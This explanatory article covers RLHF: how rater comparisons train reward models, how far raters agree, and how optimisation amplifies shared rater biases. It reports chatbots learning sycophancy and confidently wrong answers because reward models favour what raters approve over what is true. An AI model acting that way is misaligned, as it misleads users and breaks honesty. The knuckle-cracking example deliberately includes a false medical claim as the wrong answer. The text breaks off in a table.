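# The limits of human preference data: unreliable raters and chatbots rewarded for seeming right

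## How does a chatbot learn from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers. People are shown two answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many of these picks to fit a second model that scores answers, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two research groups that in 2011 independently proposed working out a machine's goal from comparisons of its behaviour, so that engineers didn't have to write the goal as a formula. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to Atari games in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI used it on InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, and then on ChatGPT.

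Chatbots learn from human preferences because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised September 2026) gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may well prefer one of them, but there is no correct poem to check it against, as there is a correct name for the president of the United States. Developers therefore use people's choices instead. They also use those choices for questions that do have a correct answer, where the answer people choose may not be the correct one.

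### From a choice to a score

RLHF begins with a starting model, a language model that has learned to predict text from the web and then to imitate example answers to questions. It picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. Suppose a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. On one try the model answers, "Probably not. The studies that looked found no more arthritis in people who crack their knuckles, though they are few and small." On another it answers, "Yes. Every crack wears away cartilage, and over the years this leads to arthritis." The first answer is correct, although the second sounds more confident.

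A rater (anyone who judges chatbot answers, paid or not) sees both answers and marks the one they think is better. The form often uses a scale, such as five points with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points, which ruled out ties, but Lambert notes that it still reduced the marks to a win or loss before training. Suppose this rater has never read anything about knuckles and picks the confident answer. The question, the two answers and the pick make one row of preference data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

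Developers next fit a reward model to these rows. It is usually a copy of the starting model with a different output: it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. To connect scores with picks, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

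With a difference of 1, exp(−1) is 0.368, and 1 / 1.368 is 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these predictions, so a score has meaning only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the picks in the data as probable as possible. Each pick adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scored one point higher than the other, 0.69 if the two were level, and 1.31 if the chosen answer scored one point lower. If 73 out of 100 raters picked the confident answer about knuckles, the total penalty would be lowest with that answer one point above the hedged one.

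Developers seldom collect a hundred ratings of one pair, though, and the reward model has to score answers that no rater saw. It bases those scores on what the chosen answers had in common. If the chosen answers to thousands of unrelated questions tended to sound confident, then sounding confident will also raise the score of an answer about knuckles.

### Training on the score

The raters' work may now be over. The chatbot answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many times.

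Left to itself, the process would chase the highest score wherever it lay, including in strange text unlike anything in the preference data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In words, the aim is the highest expected reward minus that penalty. In symbols, following Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

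Here x is the prompt and y the answer, π is the chatbot in training (strictly, the probability it gives to each possible answer), and π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β makes the penalty lighter and lets the chatbot move further from where it started. (Lambert puts β in front of the penalty, so in his book a larger β holds the chatbot closer.)

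This objective has an exact solution. The best chatbot's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(β · r), then rescaled so that the total is one. Suppose the starting model gave only two answers, the hedged one 70% of the time and the confident one 30%. If the confident answer scores one point higher, its share rises to 54% when β is 1 and 76% when β is 2. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution, and Shapira and colleagues note that they come close only if they run nearly to convergence on a flexible enough model.

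Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot. In best-of-N sampling, they generate N answers from the starting model and keep the one with the highest score. Like β, N controls how strongly the method favors high-scoring answers, and a larger N favors them more.

In either case, the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers raters have seen, and the chatbot's answers change as it trains. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, in which developers keep collecting them. Meta collected the preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages.

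Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, drops the separate reward model. It has the same objective as RLHF but trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler to run, and many developers of open models adopted it from late 2023. But it learns from the same picks, so the rater who preferred the confident answer about knuckles still pushes the chatbot towards it, as under RLHF.

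### Why ask for comparisons?

Developers could have people write example answers, and they did much of this to build early starting models. Kaufmann and colleagues note that learning from demonstrations requires people who can produce good ones, that the machine has difficulty outperforming those people, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Raters can instead compare answers. According to Lambert, a core intuition behind preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

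Raters seem able to recognise good style and clarity even when they could not write as well themselves. Their judgement is less reliable when it depends on a fact. A rater who does not know whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis cannot write the correct answer and has no reliable way to recognise it either.

Raters could instead give each answer its own mark out of five, but they would then have to decide what deserves a four and apply that standard consistently over hundreds of answers. In a comparison, they can judge each answer against the other. Kaufmann and colleagues write that comparisons suffer less from bias and inconsistency than absolute ratings. Some developers have raters rank several answers at once, which yields more information per prompt but takes more concentration.

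Comparisons lose detail, because a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information and doesn't record the reason for the choice. The rater may have preferred the confident answer about knuckles because it seemed true, because it was shorter, or because it matched what the rater's grandmother used to say. The reward model has to infer the reason from the pattern over many pairs, and the survey cites work by Tien and colleagues (2023) in which reward models trained on comparisons tied the reward to irrelevant features instead. The preferred answer may also be false, since when both answers are false, the choice shows only which one the rater found less bad.

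### Truth, approval and predicted approval

Three quantities are now in play, and the knuckle example separates them:

- **What is true or good.** The hedged answer is correct.
- **What a rater approves.** The rater picked the confident answer.
- **What the reward model predicts a rater will approve.** After enough picks of this sort, the confident answer has the higher score.

RLHF trains the chatbot only to increase the approval predicted by the reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Whether an answer is true affects its reward only to the extent that raters notice and the reward model learns how this changes their ratings.

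The way to fix a bad score depends on where the error arose. If the reward model predicted the raters' choices inaccurately, because it had too few of them to learn from or because the answer was of an unfamiliar kind, more data or a larger model may fix it. If the raters themselves were wrong, even a flawless reward model would reproduce their mistake. Shapira and colleagues illustrate this by comparing RLHF with training in which a program, such as a proof checker, sets the reward. A checker that gives high scores to wrong answers was specified incorrectly, but a learned reward that gives high scores to agreement with the user may have no such fault, since it was meant to reflect the raters' preferences and they may simply like agreement.

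Readers can easily mistake evidence about one of these quantities for evidence about another. An experiment in which people prefer confident answers measures approval, while a test in which a reward model scores confident answers higher measures predicted approval. Neither shows that a trained chatbot has become more confident, because that also depends on β and on what the starting model tended to say. A score that rises during training shows that predicted approval went up, but the answers may not have improved.

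Whether the goldfish poem is good may depend on little besides whether readers like it. But the readers who matter are the eventual users, and the rater may not be one of them.

### Who the raters are

According to Lambert, most of the preference data behind popular chatbots comes from professional workforces. A developer signs a contract with a data company, the two agree on long written instructions, and the comparisons arrive in weekly batches. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000. Developers expect to throw out much of the early batches. People who can judge mathematics or computer code are in high demand, so developers have to book them weeks ahead.

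Users also rate answers. ChatGPT has shown some of its users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer. Lambert reproduces a pair he was shown, in which the answers were so similar that choosing one would mean little. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for one or declare a tie. Many products put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down under each answer, so users rate it without comparing it to another. Some companies train on this feedback, and others use it only to evaluate their models.

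Contractors are given instructions and have no stake in the question, whereas users have a stake but no instructions, and often ask because they don't know the answer. Lambert lists as open questions whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, which risks rewarding sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy). Outsiders can do little to settle these questions because, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

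### Human preferences in 2026

In 2022, RLHF was the main step in turning a language model into a chatbot. Developers now use it alongside two other sources of reward.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program, rather than a human rater, tests whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a piece of code runs as it should. Lambert says most of the current innovation is in this method and related training for reasoning. Developers often combine verifiable rewards with rewards based on human preferences. DeepSeek trained its R1 model at length on checkable problems, then finished with a round that mixed such problems with reward models for general preferences. Lambert describes preference training as now largely about style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

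With AI feedback, a language model takes the human rater's place and picks the better answer. A human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but low in bias, while AI preference data is the reverse. He also warns about length, formatting and sycophancy in preference data, so "low in bias" probably means low compared with AI judges.

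Companies still use human comparisons, even though AI feedback is cheaper. Academic studies often find that AI feedback works about as well, but the leading companies treat their human data as a competitive advantage. How much of each goes into their latest models is not public.

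## How far do raters agree with one another and with themselves?

Two people who compare the same pair of chatbot answers typically pick the same one 60 to 77% of the time. If they chose at random, they would agree 50% of the time.

The best-known figures come from two OpenAI papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reports that raters hired to compare summaries of Reddit posts agreed with one another 72% of the time. On a subset of pairs that the researchers also judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a second group who had not taken OpenAI's screening test. The test selected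 people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, and it doesn't seem to have made them agree more.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported a lower early figure from Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which the team called poor. The team had chosen the crowdworkers for writing well, without checking their judgments of responses, and had largely let them decide what "helpful" meant.

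Later datasets mostly fall in the same range. Crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, four screened raters judged each pair and agreed 67% of the time. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4% of the time. Raters for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) did little better than chance when judging which of two arguments was more persuasive.

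| Year | Source | Material | Who against whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Raters with raters | 72% |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries (subset) | Raters with researchers | 77 ± 2% |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | General instructions | Training raters with one another | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | General instructions | Unscreened raters with one another | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
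| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Open-ended dialogue | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness and safety together | Crowdworkers with one another | 61.65% |
| 2024 | *HREF* | Instructions of 11 kinds | Each rater with the others | 67.0% |
| 2026 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports | Experts with one another | 71.4% |
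| 2026 | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasive arguments | Raters with one another | 56.0% |

Figures far outside this range often come from a different way of counting. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) agreed with their raters only 44% and 38% of the time on two tasks in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, but people were picking the best of several texts, so chance would have given less than 50%. Ties also change the result a great deal. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives half a point when only one of two raters calls a tie, and its raters' agreement on that measure was 0.72.

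### What 73% agreement means

Some agreement is luck. To correct for it, statisticians subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that raters could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

This is Cohen's kappa for two raters who pick each option equally often. It is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement and can be used for larger groups. The experts who agreed on 71.4% of research reports had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428, and the raters who agreed on 56.0% of arguments had an alpha of 0.118.

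With stronger assumptions, agreement also gives an estimate of how often raters are right. Suppose that one answer in every pair really is better, that each rater finds it with the same probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

This rearranges to (2p − 1)² = 0.46, so 2p − 1 is about 0.68 and p is about 0.84. Each rater is right about 84% of the time.

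Estimating raters' accuracy from how often they agree depends heavily on assuming that they err independently. When two raters disagree, exactly one is right, but when they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. For example, if every rater picked the confident answer about knuckle-cracking, they would all agree and all be wrong. Without assuming independence, 73% agreement is compatible with an average accuracy anywhere from 13.5% to 86.5%.

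When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three raters in the summary data, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Independent mistakes would have raised it to about 78%, so these raters' mistakes behaved almost as if they were independent. But this comparison treats the researchers' own choices as correct, so any mistake they shared with the raters would not show up.

Nvidia's datasets look much more reliable, with a kappa for helpfulness of 0.706 in *HelpSteer2* (2024) and 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Both figures are weighted kappas, which penalise small gaps between ratings much less than large ones, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages above. The initial ratings for *HelpSteer2* had a kappa of only 0.465. Nvidia collected up to five ratings per sample and kept the three that agreed best, and at least two people then reviewed each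 rating. The rise in kappa therefore comes partly from more careful work and partly from dropping the ratings that agreed least.

### Asking the same person twice

People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers took questions from participants' ChatGPT histories and generated two answers to each, one of which used personal facts about the user. Three days after their first judgments, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before 68.0% of the time.

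Participants were more consistent when their first preference was strong. When they had first called one answer "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had called it "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 (58.6%), which is hard to distinguish from a coin toss with so few cases. Switching to "about the same" also counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal. The researchers then tested their reward models only on the strong preferences.

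These raters were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what someone else would want. Ten people and 75 comparisons are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the result suggests that some of the disagreement between two raters would also appear if one rater repeated the same comparisons later in the week.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, their rating never moved by more than one point. That is a generous allowance on such a short scale, but the test did show stable judgements. Different people still disagreed, especially about whether two answers meant the same thing. The correlation between their ratings was 0.445 for similarity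 of meaning and 0.688 for similarity of form.

### Experts, outsiders and GPT-4

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of whether experts would choose differently from ordinary raters. The test used 209 pairs of answers from the chatbot Baichuan2-13B, on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. Highly educated staff with several rounds of training judged every pair, and so did people hired from the general public. Both groups could call a tie.

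The experts and outsiders gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and picked opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie, so most disagreements were about whether either answer was better. When the researchers excluded ties, agreement rose to 77%.

Yan and colleagues also report that GPT-4 agreed with the experts about 64% of the time, and they present this as a drop from 70%. The two figures aren't comparable, because GPT-4 judged only 85 pairs, which the team had picked mainly because the experts and the outsiders disagreed about them. On the same pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the outsiders 44% of the time. If anything, this suggests that its judgement was closer to the experts', but measuring how much closer would require an ordinary sample of pairs.

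### Are 39% of the labels wrong?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, flagged 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's dialogue data, as possibly wrong. They used Cleanlab, a program that, roughly, flags a label when a model confidently predicts a different one.

A flagged label may be a mistake, or it may be a correct judgement that the model failed to predict, perhaps because the case was unusual.

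Another reason to doubt the 39% is that Pan and colleagues seem to have labelled each chosen answer good and each rejected answer bad. They train reward models on single answers, each with its own label, and they count 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF, about twice the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. If they did label answers this way, a good answer that narrowly lost to a better one would look mislabelled even if the rater had made no mistake. The dataset also combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and a refusal may deserve to win in one and lose in the other.

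The agreement rate suggests an error rate well below 39%. If researchers and crowdworkers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 24% of the time, though this estimate is also rough.

The same program flagged 1.44% of the labels in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and 47.77% in SHP. A difference this large probably comes as much from how people built each dataset as from how carefully the raters worked.

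### When there may be no preference to record

The calculations so far assume that the rater prefers one of the answers. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption. Drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions, they describe several ways a rating can fail to record a stable preference.

Sometimes a person has no opinion but gives an answer anyway. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The results can change a lot when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option.

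People also construct preferences on the spot. They react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. Such a preference is real but temporary, and it depends on what the wording or setting brought to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it may still be worth training on. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of settings, for example, weakly prefers A. They object to training on choices that depend on something a reward model should not learn, such as which answer appeared first.

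Raters may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third may want advice to act on. Each may answer consistently, so asking them again will not reveal the problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, to see how common inconsistency is. Both contain scores from 0 to 100 for things like the quality of a chatbot's reply or the harmfulness of a request. These are largely ratings of values and harm, and they don't test whether people can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

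The researchers looked for cases in which one person had scored two very similar items, and called the scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. The scores were inconsistent in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had rated an identical prompt and reply more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a person might reasonably see as balanced or as evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a real but unsettled opinion. These shares cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The researchers also sorted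 the cases partly by their own view of which replies could give anyone a reason for a preference.

PluriHarms examined seven pairs of similar requests scored by 100 people. Three of the pairs meant the same thing in different words, and on those, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One rater scored a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. With so few pairs, the exact rate could depend heavily on which requests happened to be similar.

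The inconsistency is more troubling because it doesn't seem to push harm scores up as often as down. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

This shows that the choice of raters can matter a great deal, but without an independent measure of harm, we can't tell whether the new verdicts were better. Part of the link between consistency and high scores may also be arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly every request at 95 will have a high average and little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters this way would produce a better reward model.

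They also argue that inattention does not explain everything, because inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and judge clear cases reliably. They agree that better statistical models of noise exist, but argue that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording. They suggest repeating a small share of items to address the objection that checking is too expensive, and this seems cheap enough. Developers could not use demographic, political or psychological traits to screen out inconsistent raters beforehand, because those traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

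### Why raters disagree

The simplest cause of disagreement is that the two answers are close in quality. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs of summaries from the OpenAI data, one on which 22 raters split 11 to 11 and another on which all 22 picked the same summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they discussed the pairs. People could therefore resolve much of the disagreement on hard pairs by pointing out what the other had missed, or perhaps by giving in.

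Close pairs may become more common as chatbots improve. Bai and colleagues expected this and found that their reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when both answers had high scores.

Vague instructions add to the problem. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when asked about each separately, but 61.65% when asked for a single overall verdict. To give an overall verdict, raters must decide how much weight to give each quality, and they may decide differently.

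Some disagreement is a matter of taste. The experts who compared research reports had a kappa of 0.503 on law and regulation but 0.348 on the arts. Even with very good instructions, raters could still prefer different essays about painting.

Expertise also matters, and trained people and crowdworkers can disagree widely. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowdworkers with human coders on texts from 14 research papers and found an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.199 between the two groups. The task was text classification, so this is only indirect evidence about preferences. Preference raters often have the further difficulty of judging responses to someone else's prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the user had wanted, and acknowledged that the raters could get this wrong.

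#### Time, pay and strain

Checking an answer takes time, so raters paid by the task lose money when they stop to look something up. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, but kept only raters who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues got about 80% of their data from workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks. These workers produced data much faster than freelancers on Upwork, where it was easier to pay by the hour and so to encourage very high-quality work. When a slower chatbot held the workers up, they told the researchers, who raised their pay.

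Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that working for a long time under distressing conditions may also change which answers raters reward. The distress might come from the answers themselves, or it might carry over from labelling violent or abusive material for part of the day.

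The effects of raters' good and bad days would tend to average out if they were independent and favored no particular answer. But if most raters worked under the same strain and it pushed their choices the same way, collecting more ratings would not remove the effect. Quality control based on agreement would not detect it either, because the affected raters would agree with one another.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but they have not shown that it is true. They note that most public evidence of strain among data workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less about people who rank chatbot answers. A proper test would need records of workload, breaks and earlier assignments, which public datasets usually lack.

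#### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. Developers who look for low agreement may not catch this, because chatbots often agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the majority of human raters 72.0% of the time, while two humans matched each other 56.0% of the time. A majority is easier to match than one person, since individual quirks partly cancel out. Across the 14 papers in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, language models also agreed with the human coders more than crowdworkers did, with an alpha of 0.329.

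The two AI judges in *Distill, Debate, Discover* gave the same verdict 82.0% of the time, compared with 44.0% for the two humans. If many raters quietly used chatbots, agreement would probably rise and the project would look better run, even though its "human" data would contain fewer human judgements. You can't tell from an agreement rate how many raters do this.

### Disagreement as information

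Many researchers think it is a mistake to treat disagreement as error. If half of a chatbot's users want a short answer and half want a long one, a split vote is the correct result. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe research that takes this view. In one study, Davani and colleagues trained models to keep each rater's judgements separate, and these outperformed models trained on the majority vote on subjective tasks.

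Disagreement can also make training data more useful. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the OpenAI summary data. One set contained the pairs that raters agreed on most, one contained the pairs they agreed on least, one covered a range of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on comparisons that were not in its training data.

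The low-agreement pairs produced by far the worst model. The best model came from the set with a range of agreement levels, ahead of the set on which raters agreed most. Gooding and Mansoor think a model often learns little from a pair that everyone finds easy, since one summary may simply be ungrammatical. Models can learn about tone or concision from harder pairs.

The models also learned to recognise different qualities. The researchers compared each model's scores with expert ratings of other summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order. The model trained on a spread of pairs did best at recognising summaries that selected the important content, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.51 for the high-agreement model. The high-agreement model was much better at recognising summaries faithful to the original facts, at 0.75 against 0.35. A developer who keeps only the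 pairs on which everyone agrees may therefore get a reward model that is better at judging factual accuracy but worse at judging whether a summary includes the important content.

Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues tried dropping the ratings that people were less sure of and leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers. Neither change improved the reward model.

Not every disagreement is valuable. Someone who scores the same "Hello" at 10 and then at 100 is being inconsistent rather than expressing a minority taste. Developers can identify some of these cases by showing raters the same pair again after a few days. If two raters repeat their opposite choices, they may want different things from a chatbot, or they may have read the instructions differently. To find out which, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend comparing groups of raters statistically or asking raters in interviews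 how they understood the question.

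## When do rating errors cancel out, and when does training enlarge them?

Random errors, which raters make independently and in no common direction, tend to cancel out over many ratings. When many raters share a bias, such as a liking for confident answers, more ratings only measure that bias more precisely. RLHF can then turn a slight shared bias into the chatbot's usual behaviour.

### Random error

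Suppose 90% of raters would pick the hedged, correct answer about knuckle-cracking, but a faulty form swaps 20% of the recorded picks at random. The hedged answer now wins a comparison if a rater picked it and the form left the pick alone, or if a rater picked the other answer and the form swapped it:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a score lead of 2.20, and a 74% preference to a lead of 1.05. The swaps roughly halve the lead, but the hedged answer still scores higher. In general, swapping a share ε of the picks multiplies a preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε, so two answers keep their order as long as the form swaps fewer than half the picks.

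Random error means developers need more ratings, because a smaller margin is harder to detect. For two answers of similar quality, they need about three times as many ratings when 20% of picks are wrong, six times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%. Random error also shrinks large score differences the most. With 20% of picks wrong, no answer can win more than 80% of its recorded comparisons, however good it is, so no score lead can exceed 1.39. A dangerous answer may then score not much lower than a dull one.

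Having several people rate the same pair helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. On that assumption, 73% agreement between raters implies that each is right about 84% of the time. The majority of five such raters is right about 97% of the time.

Reward models also tolerate a lot of random error in practice. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of the comparisons in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They conclude that performance stays robust until 30 to 40% of the labels have been swapped. With 30% swapped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons.

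Those percentages overstate how much the reward models learned, because guessing is right half the time. A model whose best accuracy was 70% would keep 71% of that accuracy even if it learned nothing. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and that model may have learned very little. The swaps also added to errors already in the data. If 24% of the HH-RLHF labels were already wrong, as 63% agreement roughly suggests, swapping 30% at random would bring the total to about 40%.

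Shen and colleagues explain the robustness by examining the reward model's confidence. As they swapped more labels, the probability that the model gave to the better answer moved towards 0.5, usually without crossing it, and an accuracy test counts 0.51 and 0.95 as equally correct. With 30% of labels swapped in the UltraFeedback dataset, the model's calibration error, which measures the gap between its probabilities and how often it was right, even fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The lost confidence still matters for RLHF, which uses how much higher one answer scores than another as well as which one scores higher.

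Raters probably make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality than when one is clearly better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, simulated this by replacing the raters with a large reward model that picked at random, with odds based on its own scores. It often reversed close comparisons and seldom reversed clear ones, changing 33.6% of 300,000 labels. More data still improved the best results a developer could get, and the improvement followed the same kind of curve as with clean labels. The curve fit slightly less well, and the researchers suspect that the pattern needs more comparisons to emerge clearly.

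### Shared bias

Now suppose the raters make no slips but all prefer confident wording. Without that preference, the accurate answer would lead by 0.5 and win 62% of comparisons. The wrong answer's confident wording adds 1.0 to its score, so it leads by 0.5 and wins 62% instead.

Adding raters makes this worse. A majority vote among five raters picks the wrong answer 72% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 picks it about 99% of the time.

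This can happen even if the raters never influence one another, because each is more likely to pick the wrong answer. Two raters would agree 53% of the time whether the 62% favoured the right answer or the wrong one.

The same bonus does much less harm where raters can easily see which answer is accurate, so shared bias is most dangerous on questions that raters can barely judge. When accuracy is easy to judge, an accurate answer that would lead by 3 without the bonus still leads by 2 and wins 88% of comparisons.

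A bias can also matter when it affects only some of the ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case in which strain affects 20% of judgements and raises one answer's chance of winning those by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that answer rises from 50% to 53%, which a reward model would fit by scoring it 0.12 higher than the other. They chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured the real ones.

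They also consider raters who work for the same vendor under the same conditions, which makes their judgements correlated. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the ratings carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes every estimate from the data less certain without changing the average size of the bias, so a developer who treats the 1,000 raters as independent will be far too confident.

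### How training enlarges a lead

A lead of 0.12 sounds harmless, but its effect depends on β, the optimisation pressure. To see how, imagine moving a sliver of probability from answer A to answer B. The expected reward changes in proportion to r(B) − r(A), and the penalty for leaving the starting model changes in proportion to

(1/β) · [log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − log(π(A)/π₀(A))]

where π₀ is the starting model's probability for an answer and π is the trained chatbot's. While the gain in reward exceeds the extra penalty, moving more probability to B improves the total. At the optimum the two are equal, which rearranges to

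π(B)/π(A) = π₀(B)/π₀(A) × exp(β · [r(B) − r(A)])

Training therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(β × lead), so the best chatbot weights each of the starting model's answers by exp(β × r).

Suppose the starting model gives confident wrong answers 20% of the time and correct ones 80% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the wrong answers have a lead of 1. At β = 1 the odds become 2.7 to 4, so 40% of the output is wrong. At β = 3 they become 20.1 to 4, and 83% is wrong. A lead of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the wrong answer in a direct comparison, so at β = 3 the chatbot gives the wrong answer more often than raters would pick it.

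| Share before training | Reward lead | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
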